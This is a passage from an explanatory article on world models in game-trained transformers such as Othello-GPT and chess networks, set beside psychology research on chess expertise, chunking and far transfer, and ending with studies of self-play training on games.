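| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **R** | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **D** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the middle column, x₁ and x₂ agree in two rows and x₃ and x₄ agree in all four, so R is 6/8. Each row also allows four comparisons between an input from A and one from B. The two inputs differ in 4 of these 16 comparisons, so D is 4/16. A perfect network scores only 0.5 on D here, because A and B share a label half the time by chance. The researchers rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

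A new transformer was trained on 20 million Othello games, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on Othello games had not made the network more inclined to treat the board as the state. Four other kinds of network also scored well below 1.

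The same training helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the untrained version. The probe's result may be less favourable partly because it uses random labels. If a network stores the board square by square, two boards that differ by one disc will have similar activations, and after 100 examples the network will often give them the same label. That lowers its score for distinguishing states even if it has recorded both boards correctly.

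The low score for respecting state is harder to dismiss, because move lists that lead to the same board should get the same label whatever the task. The activations probably also carry information about move order, which fine-tuning can pick up. The test covers only openings of up to ten moves, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens later in a game.

### Boards with the same legal moves

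The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. They calculated D separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five kinds of network scored lower when the moves were the same. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. But when the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors and still allowed exactly the right moves.

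Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why training might produce this pattern. Some discs don't affect which moves are legal next, so the network can get them wrong without making its next prediction worse. It can still learn to track them in two indirect ways. Later predictions draw on earlier activations, so training favors information that becomes useful several moves later. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns where a disc matters will also run where it doesn't.

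Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello network and found that linear probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately than the relevant ones. They split each training step into its sources and estimated that direct pressure to predict the next move helped the network represent relevant squares but had no clear effect on irrelevant ones, which depended on the two indirect routes. We should therefore expect a network trained on next moves to record some squares weakly.

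### Planets and the choice of state

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also applies the probe to physics. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force and then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

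*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original experiment encoded space. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. Its internal map of positions remained distorted, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity.

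Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from accumulating. When a network received 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly, but recovered the force less well. When it received only two, they recovered the force better than the dimensions. The networks that fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done, predicted future positions more accurately than those that encoded Newton's force. A network can therefore fail a test for the Newtonian state while representing a different state that suits its task better. The objection that a test looked for the wrong state is weaker for Othello, where the board is the obvious candidate, although the legal next moves turned out to be another.

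### The local rules inside Othello-GPT

All these experiments mainly test the network from outside. In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers examined how the random-games version of Othello-GPT computes the board, and concluded that it had probably learned a "bag of heuristics". They studied individual neurons, units within a layer that each compute one number from the activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of their examples, a neuron that shifts the record of b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours" if a player has just moved to a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied.

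The rule is often right, because a disc on a4 frequently flips the discs beside it. But it doesn't take into account who owned b4 and c4 before the move, so it sometimes changes the record wrongly, and other neurons correct the error in later layers. In the 2024 analysis, the network's record of a square often switched back and forth between layers before it settled, which fits a process of adding up many unreliable clues.

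A person following a game of Othello can update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. A transformer like Othello-GPT has little opportunity to do this, because it has only eight layers and can't feed its finished board from one move back into the early layers for the next. It has to process many moves in parallel, and rules that each cover a small part of the board are a natural way to do so.

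Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by a "yours" and then a "mine" along a diagonal. The 2024 analysis counted 1,036 such patterns in Othello. It found neurons in three of the later layers that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Its conclusion was tentative because the researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the local rules.

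*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions in a row about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

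The researchers then replaced these well-explained neurons, across several layers, with the outputs of their trees, and the network still chose legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees had therefore captured much of what these neurons contribute.

A narrower experiment tested particular rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that seemed to detect it. They then compared positions containing that pattern with positions in which a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the chosen pattern and 0.76% of cases with a different one. This tenfold difference supports the proposed rules,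 but the move kept a substantial probability in most cases, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Some of those parts may not implement local rules. The same paper cites separate work that found more general circuits for passing on changes in a disc's ownership.

### Can local rules add up to the board?

A network that uses local rules may still have a world model. A calculator adds numbers with simple electronic switches, none of which performs addition alone. Othello's rule for legal moves is itself local, since a move needs only one suitable line of discs. If a network detected all 1,036 patterns correctly, it would apply the complete rule case by case. The decision trees for neurons in layers 5 and 6 take the contents of squares as inputs, so those neurons probably use the network's record of the board.

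This reply implies that a network whose local rules cover the game properly should handle boards correctly however the players reached them. The random-games network largely does so in the compression test and the games with replaced moves. The championship network fails the same tests, so whatever rules it learned are not enough to work out the board in general.

Even the random-games network is less reliable in some positions. A player with no legal move must pass, and the written record doesn't mark passes, so counting moves to work out whose turn it is would fail after one. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall and 98.67% of the time after a pass. The network clearly doesn't depend on counting alone, but its error rate after a pass is about twenty times its overall rate.

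Mistakes also become more likely late in a game. *From States to Dynamics* measured the total probability the same network gave to illegal moves, not just whether its top prediction was legal, and found that this total rose to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on the network's activations could still distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. The study included no interventions on these signals, so it's unclear whether the network uses them.

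### Disagreements about evidence and about words

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can measure whether a network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same board, and the answer depends on the network's training data. They can also test what caused the failure in the orbital experiment, and Liu and colleagues made progress on this by changing the encoding.

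Whether heuristics and world models exclude each other depends on the definition of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that the state be recoverable. They say a network can combine a world model with brittle heuristics, and they give Othello-GPT as an example. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* requires the state to guide how a network generalises to new tasks, so an Othello network can meet the first definition but not the second.

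Beckmann and Queloz distinguish tracking the state of the world from grasping a compact principle that connects many facts, and argue that both can coexist with cruder mechanisms in one model. The random-games network tracks the board well, but nobody has shown that it has a compact version of the rules. The evidence on that point is incomplete because the decision trees leave more than half the neurons in layer 5 without a good explanation.

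## What did research on chess experts find about transfer?

Psychologists debated a similar question about people long before anyone trained a neural network on chess. A chess master's skill might come from a general ability, such as an unusually good memory, or from a large stock of patterns that apply only to chess. An unusually good memory would also help a master outside chess, for example in learning Italian, but knowing chess patterns would not.

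### Five seconds with a chess position

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players a position and asked them to find the best move. According to Chassy and Gobet's *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011), he found hardly any difference in how far ahead or how widely players of different strength searched. But he had mostly compared grandmasters with other strong players, and later studies that included weaker players found that better players do search more. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić mention a grandmaster who looked 20 moves ahead for each side in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025). Deeper search could not explain, however, why the stronger players in de Groot's study already understood the position better after five seconds.

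William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed an explanation in 1973. They showed players a position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. Players tend to place pieces in bursts separated by short pauses, and Chase and Simon treated each burst as one unit in memory. A master's bursts contained more pieces than a weaker player's. The same was true when players copied a position that stayed in view.

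Chase and Simon used the word *chunk* for a familiar group of pieces that an expert stores and recognises as one unit. A typical example is White's king on g1, rook on f1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, an arrangement that appears in a great many games. A master remembers it as a single item, while a beginner has to remember each of the five pieces and its square. The theory assumes that everyone's short-term memory holds about seven items. A beginner who stores one piece per item will remember seven pieces out of 25, but a master whose items average three and a half pieces will remember nearly all of them. Some chunks also bring to mind moves that tend to work in such positions, so a master can think of a good move almost immediately.

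Rough estimates of how many chunks a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000, and come from computer simulations of the recall task. Chassy and Gobet estimated another kind of chess knowledge, the opening moves that players learn by heart. In 76,562 games from 2008, they recorded when a player first left the known sequences. Stronger players followed these sequences for longer, and Chassy and Gobet calculated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Each move is useful in only one position, so this knowledge can't help much even elsewhere in chess.

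Chase and Simon thought that a chunk contained at most five or six pieces. Later experiments suggested that experts also use larger units. Some experts, for example, could remember several briefly shown boards at once. Fernand Gobet and Simon therefore revised chunking theory in the 1990s. In their *template theory*, chunks that a player sees frequently grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for a popular opening might fix the central pawns and leave a slot for the square of a particular bishop. The expert then only has to recognise the opening and fill in the slots.

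Pauses are an imperfect way to identify chunks, since a player may hesitate for other reasons. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, counted pieces as a chunk only if the person recalled them together on two separate attempts. They tested 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. On positions from real games, the largest chunk averaged 4.56 pieces for the players and 2.60 for the others. Among the rated players, those with higher ratings had larger chunks.

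Chase and Simon thought that knowledge of chess explained why neighbouring pieces in a chunk tend to share a colour, stand close together, or attack or defend one another. But Gong and colleagues found almost as many of these links in the chunks of people who couldn't play. Only the links of attack and defence were clearly more common among players. People apparently group nearby pieces of the same colour without training, so some of the structure that psychologists attributed to chess knowledge may be ordinary visual grouping.

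### Recalling shuffled boards, notes and programs

Chase and Simon also tested players on boards with randomly shuffled pieces. The master's large advantage disappeared, and for years most psychologists believed that experts remember random positions no better than beginners. This seemed to rule out the idea that masters simply have better memories, because a better memory should help with any arrangement.

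Chess experts turned out to recall shuffled boards slightly better than weaker players, which contradicted the earlier belief but supported chunking theory. Gobet and Simon had built a computer model called CHREST, which learns chunks from chess positions and then attempts the recall task. Versions with many chunks did a little better on shuffled boards than versions with few, because a shuffled board contains some familiar groups by accident and a larger store is more likely to include them. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly recount in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (2015) that the existing experiments, taken together, showed the same small advantage in people.

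Two other psychologists, Vicente and Wang, objected that these boards weren't truly random. Shuffling the pieces from a real game still leaves one white king and at most eight black pawns, and experts might exploit such regularities. They predicted that the experts' advantage would disappear if every type of piece were equally likely to appear. CHREST's simulations implied that it would shrink but not disappear. When Gobet and a colleague ran the experiment, the experts still had an advantage, close to the size CHREST had predicted.

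Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, asked whether experts outside chess also have better memory for random material from their own field. They collected experiments in which researchers had shuffled material such as the lines of a computer program, the notes on a musical stave, or sentences about a hockey match. They pooled the results from 28 samples and 903 people in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and recall.

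| Field | Samples | Correlation between expertise and recall of shuffled material |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | 0.69 |
| Games (chess, bridge, shogi) | 11 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 6 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 3 | 0.30 (not statistically significant) |
| Other | 3 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) |

The overall figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak results often go unpublished. After estimating how many such studies were missing, Sala and Gobet put the correlation at 0.29, which means expertise accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall. But experts did better than novices in 49 of a larger set of 55 samples, which included studies that hadn't reported enough detail for the main analysis.

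The high figure for music is probably due more to the test than to the musicians' skill. In several of the music experiments, people had to recall five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, which allows only 59,049 arrangements. A shuffled chess position, with more than 20 pieces on 64 squares, has far more possible arrangements, so shuffled music is much more likely to resemble something a musician has seen before.

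Experts' small advantage on shuffled material doesn't prove that chunks produce it. Experts might attempt to recall more items, but in one chess study they still did better after the researchers accounted for wrongly placed pieces. They might also have started with better short-term memories. Sala and Gobet think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices, and this kind of memory declines with age. Gong and colleagues looked for the chunks themselves and found that players' largest chunks on shuffled boards averaged 2.64 pieces, against 2.08 for non-players, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 50. The best evidence for chunks is therefore that the theory predicted the advantage when nobody expected it, and that the advantage then appeared in several fields.

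### Playing outside one's own openings

If chess skill consists largely of specific patterns, a player should do worse in positions where those patterns are less common. Chess is good for testing this because players specialise in particular openings, and ratings make it easy to find specialists of equal strength. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) recruited players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two openings. Each player recalled positions and solved problems from both openings.

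In both tasks, players did better with their own opening, performing about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. That is a difference of 200 rating points, which gives the stronger player about a 76% chance of winning a game. Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, who summarise the experiment in *No level up!* (2014), report that all but one of the players got their best results in their own opening. Players also followed fewer lines of play and looked further ahead in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones.

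The experiment compared the same people in two settings, so differences in intelligence or motivation between people can't explain the result. It also shows that skill can drop even when the new task is very similar to the familiar one, since the rules, pieces and aim are identical in both openings. But the players kept most of their skill. As Chassy and Gobet put it, a grandmaster outside her own openings plays like a master, who is still far better than an ordinary club player. Studies of doctors working outside their speciality show a similar partial loss. The doctors fall back on more general methods, which work less well than specialised knowledge but much better than nothing.

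### When a familiar solution blocks a better one

Knowledge can also make a problem harder to solve. In a classic experiment, people had to measure a quantity of water using jugs of known sizes. The first five problems had the same solution. The next looked similar but needed a different one, and many people said it was impossible. But people who hadn't seen the earlier problems solved it easily. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set.

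A familiar solution can keep chess experts from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* describes problems that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution reduced the experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. In a related study, experts had to find the quickest checkmate. They found a well-known checkmate that took five moves but missed one that took three. They said they were looking for alternatives, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. Other experts easily found the shorter checkmate when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar one no longer worked.

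Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect when they gave four problems to 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it, while most of the novices avoided it too. One of these three resembled a "smothered mate", in which White gives up a rook on g8 so that Black's own pieces trap the king, and a knight then delivers checkmate from f7. Here a black bishop on h5 guarded f7, so the plan failed.

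Experts check the moves that pattern recognition suggests and reject those that fail. They are most likely to miss a better move when the familiar one works well enough that nothing prompts them to look further. Greater playing strength offers some protection, since the strongest players in *Inflexibility of experts* were the least affected.

### Does chess improve anything else?

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. This *common-elements theory* predicts that *near transfer*, between similar tasks, will be common and *far transfer*, between loosely related ones, will be rare. Geometry should help with calculus, for instance, but Latin grammar should not. Gobet, Johnston and colleagues give the example of a pianist, whose knowledge of musical theory helps her understand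 a violin concerto but doesn't enable her to play it. If chess skill consists mostly of remembered chess patterns, it should transfer very little, because those patterns don't occur in other subjects such as algebra.

Some evidence appears to show that chess skill transfers to other tasks. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 very strong players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students of similar age. The players solved 98% of the problems in the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which people move balls between pegs to match a target, while the students solved 72%. The players also did much better on short sums that invite a quick wrong answer. Campitelli and colleagues argue that earlier studies found small differences because their tests had little in common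 with chess, whereas these tasks require people to think ahead and resist their first answer.

But comparisons like this can't show that chess caused the difference. People who are good at planning may be more likely to take up chess, enjoy it and become grandmasters. Earlier results with the same puzzle were also mixed. One study found an advantage for chess players, while another, which limited thinking time, did not. To measure the effect of chess itself, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others, then compare the groups.

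Many researchers have tested whether chess lessons improve schoolchildren's other skills. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, put the average benefit at 0.34 standard deviations across cognitive and school tests, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. But nearly all the studies compared chess lessons with ordinary schooling, so the children may have tried harder because they had a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher. Any novel activity might have the same effect. An *active control group* addresses this problem by giving the other children something equally new and engaging to do.

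Few chess studies had an active control group, but many studies of music lessons and memory training did. Far transfer nearly disappeared when researchers used active controls. The benefit of music lessons was 0.25 compared with ordinary activities and 0.03 compared with active controls. For exercises that train working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. The same exercises still produced near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by more than 0.4 with either kind of control group.

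Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, then pooled ten meta-analyses of far transfer, covering several kinds of training. They applied stricter rules, requiring tests both before and after training and excluding groups in which people had chosen to take part. Eighteen of the 24 chess studies didn't meet these rules. After they removed those studies and added three newer ones, the average benefit of chess fell from 0.34 to 0.13 standard deviations. The table shows some of their estimates, in the same units.

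| Training | All accepted studies | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

They concluded that far transfer is zero for every kind of training and every group of people they examined, and called its absence "an invariant of human cognition". The chess evidence is too weak to support this claim. Only three chess studies had active controls, and their results are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.25. When a statistical test found no clear sign of a benefit, the researchers also generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero, which may make different kinds of training look more alike than they are. But even without the correction,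 the average across all ten meta-analyses was only 0.04 with active controls. A large general benefit is therefore very unlikely, though a small one from chess remains possible.

### Chess in the classroom

In the largest single test, researchers from the Institute of Education in London followed 1,965 pupils in England, aged nine and ten, who had 25 to 30 hours of chess lessons, and a comparison group of 1,900 pupils who had none. Classes were assigned to the groups at random. The researchers found no difference between the groups in national tests of mathematics, science or literacy.

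Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, raise two objections to the trial. The pupils sat the tests a year after the lessons ended, so the trial could have missed a short-lived benefit, though a benefit that disappears within a year would be of limited use to schools. The mathematics test may also have been too easy to show improvement among the strongest pupils, because about half the pupils scored above 75%. Both objections are reasonable, although one of the three authors worked for an organisation that promotes chess in schools.

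Like most chess studies, the English trial had no active control group. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments in Italian schools that each had one. In the first, 233 children learned chess, learned checkers or had only their usual lessons. Afterwards the three groups did about equally well on a test of mathematical problems, with the chess group slightly behind. In the second, with only 52 children, chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class did about as well as the class with normal lessons, and the Go class did somewhat worse. Because there was only one class in each condition, the results may reflect differences between the classes more than the games. The mathematics test was also very hard for these children, who typically solved about two of its six problems, so it may have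 missed small gains.

A Danish study, *Your move* (Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede, 2017), was more encouraging. It followed 482 children in the first three years of school. For 323 of them, a chess lesson replaced one of the four weekly mathematics lessons, for about 30 lessons in total. Their mathematics scores improved by 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations more than those of the other children, even though they spent less time on ordinary mathematics. The gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between schools and children, but the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. Head teachers chose which classes got chess, so assignment was not random. A single enthusiast taught all the chess lessons, sometimes with the regular teacher in the room.

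Even if the Danish gain is real, it may not be far transfer. The lessons followed a workbook called *Chess+Math*, and in a typical exercise children worked out how many pieces a knight could take, which is partly counting. The children improved most on number sequences. They may have learned some mathematics during the chess lessons, which would produce the kind of gain that common-elements theory predicts. Rosholm and colleagues also describe a randomised study of 931 pupils, in which chess lessons improved mathematical problem-solving only when the instructors taught methods for solving chess problems. That result is harder to explain as mathematics learned in chess lessons, though ways of tackling a problem could be a common element of the two subjects.

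Recent studies haven't settled the question. *Benefits of Playing at School* (2024) reports on 234 pupils aged eight to ten, some of whom played modern board games in 15 sessions while a comparison group had ordinary lessons. The players gained more on some tests of memory and mathematics, though novelty could explain part of the difference. Some of the clearest gains were in the number skills of children who had played number games, which again looks like near transfer. *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development* (2025) reports that chess lessons improved young children's attention, memory, reasoning and emotional resilience. Gains this broad are hard to attribute to chess unless the other children did something equally new and engaging.

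### One learner with two tasks, or two groups with one test

Most of what chess players know helps them only in chess, and some of it helps only in the openings they have studied. But the finding that experts rely on small, familiar patterns seems to hold for musicians, programmers and bridge players too. These results are consistent, because if experts in every field build up a store of specific patterns, each expert's store will be of little use in other fields.

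The English trial tested whether chess lessons improve mathematics, while the experiments with shuffled music and programs tested whether a finding about chess players also holds for other experts. Whether the programmers could play chess didn't matter in those experiments. The failure of chess lessons to improve mathematics is therefore no reason to doubt that a finding about chess players' memory also holds for mathematicians.

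Findings also do not extend automatically from one field to another. Experts' advantage on shuffled material was clear in games, music and programming but uncertain in sports, which had only three samples. Psychologists had good reason to expect the advantage to extend, because chess players and programmers have the same kind of memory and differ mainly in what they have practised. Game-trained transformers and general-purpose language models share a basic design but differ enormously in size and training data, so a finding about one needs its own test on the other.

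## Do models trained on games generalise as human experts do?

Chess players lose part of their strength in openings they haven't studied, and chess lessons do little or nothing to improve their mathematics. Researchers have run comparable tests on transformers, using unusual chess positions, variants with different rules, and reasoning problems unrelated to games. These tests measure a model's behaviour rather than its internal representations. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 chess studies on people and machines, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out that all such tests are hard to interpret, because a model that seems to know chess may have skills that carry over to new situations or may have met similar patterns in training.

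### Boards with three queens

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, dealt with this difficulty by controlling the training data. They started with about 528 million positions from online games, each labelled with the move Stockfish preferred. They then removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the preferred move in the remaining positions, so a board with three white queens was *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

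Like AlphaZero, this network receives the current board, though as a line of text. The experiment therefore tests how well it has learned rules and strategy, but not whether it can keep track of the board during a game.

The researchers also created more extreme boards, with two kings, two to four white rooks and between three and fifteen white knights. The table shows how often the network's move was legal, how often it matched Stockfish's first choice, and how often the network solved a whole puzzle, which took between three and four moves on average.

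| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish | Whole puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Random knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

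The network nearly always followed the rules. Its only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their king from attack. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece.

The quality of the network's moves held up in puzzles but not elsewhere. Part of the difference comes from measuring quality by agreement with Stockfish's choice. A puzzle usually has one good move, while a player with three queens may have many, so a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and still win. But on boards with extra pieces, only 43% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten, compared with 94% on ordinary boards, so its choices probably did get worse. On the boards full of knights, the figure was 13.8%, about the same as for random moves, since White typically has roughly 70 legal moves on these boards.

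These results make sense if the network learned the rules for how pieces move separately from how to choose good moves. A knight moves the same way whether the board has two knights or fifteen, but the best move depends on the whole board. Human experts also lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are shuffled, although remembering a board is a different task from choosing a move.

### Why other chess models look more brittle

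In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about language models trained on chess. Tang trained several versions of KinGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights, on positions paired with their best moves. The main test had 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, which gave 600 positions.

A version of KinGPT trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found a correct move in 81.7% of the test positions. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights that other researchers had trained further on chess games and websites, found one in 27.9%. (Despite its name, ChessGPT is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT.) But a version of KinGPT trained only on positions from Stockfish's games against weaker copies of itself found a correct move 2.2% of the time and a legal move 28.3% of the time.

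That last result seems to conflict with the finding by Mészáros and colleagues that their network's moves were almost always legal. The amount of training data probably explains most of the difference. Tang's weakest version was trained on 54,681 positions, while the network of Mészáros and colleagues had nearly 10,000 times as many. Tang's version also went through each position thousands of times, which encourages memorisation. Tang accepts that the failure doesn't count directly against models trained on far more games.

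The form of the input matters too. ChessGPT takes instructions in words, and its developers reported that accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the instructions included an evaluation of the position. On Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%. Tang also gave the hint to two general language models of similar size, trained on the same text, and the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0% in one and fell from 19.3% to 3.1% in the other. The network with 270 million weights always receives the board in one fixed format, so the wording of a request can't affect it.

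Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. In the experiments, a tiny network trained on puzzles beat much larger models, so puzzle scores are weak evidence of a broad understanding of chess. But the experiments don't show that the tiny network only matches patterns, because Tang never tested it on kinds of boards missing from its training data. That test could distinguish memorised patterns from more general rules.

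### New starting positions and a new aim

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are of little use. The other rules are almost unchanged. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Its moves were legal almost as often in Chess960 (99.4%) as in standard chess (99.9%), but it placed third of the six players in standard chess and only fifth in Chess960. Measured against each of its five opponents, its rating was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960.

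This loss is close to the roughly 200 points that human specialists lost outside their own openings. The comparison is rough, since the ratings come from different systems and the specialists still started from the usual position. The loss also depended on the network's opponents. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suspect that people also play worse without their memorised openings, whereas Stockfish calculates its moves afresh in both games. Lichess rates each variant separately, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the network also ranked similarly among the players of each, ahead of 48.5% in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960.

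The network did much worse at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it came last in the tournament and was ahead of only 8.4% of players on Lichess. It won more games as Black than as White, even though Black's aim was new to it. This is probably because capturing pieces also usually helps in ordinary chess, so the habit of capturing carried over.

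A person who takes up Horde reads the rules first. The network received only the board, with no sign that the aim had changed, so its failure doesn't show how well it would adapt if someone could explain the game to it. A general-purpose language model can at least receive such an explanation.

### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

Researchers look for far transfer by training general-purpose language models on games and testing them on other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple trading game. At each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move. The training included no mathematics problems.

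The only reward was the result of the game. Let R be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and let b be the recent average result for whoever plays that role in that game. After each game, training adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote in proportion to

A = R − b

so that the reasoning and moves become more likely if the player did better than usual for that role, and less likely if it did worse. Subtracting b stops the model from getting credit just for moving first in a game that favours the first player.

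The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives the average scores. A *base* model has learned mainly to predict text. The last two models in the table had also been trained to follow instructions or solve problems before they played any games.

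| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (base) | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B (base) | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (follows instructions) | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (trained to reason) | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Playing against random opponents didn't produce these gains, and playing against fixed opponents produced smaller ones. So the improvement didn't come merely from more training or from learning how to format an answer during a game.

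*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the smallest model with the original code and got mixed results. The model's score on one mathematics competition fell from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. On another mathematics test, its score rose from about 24% to 42%. The competition has only 40 problems, so the fall amounts to two answers, and none of these individual scores deserves much weight.

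Feng and colleagues suspected that rewarding wins alone also rewards reasoning that is useful only in the game, such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning and changed the training signal to

A′ = Aφ + 0.2ψ

where φ is higher for general methods, such as listing every case, and ψ is higher if the reasoning develops from turn to turn. This version scored 60% on the competition where the repeat of SPIRAL had scored 45%. But GPT-4 was now in effect teaching a style of reasoning, so some of the gain may come from its grades and not from the games.

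### Separating games from everything else in the training

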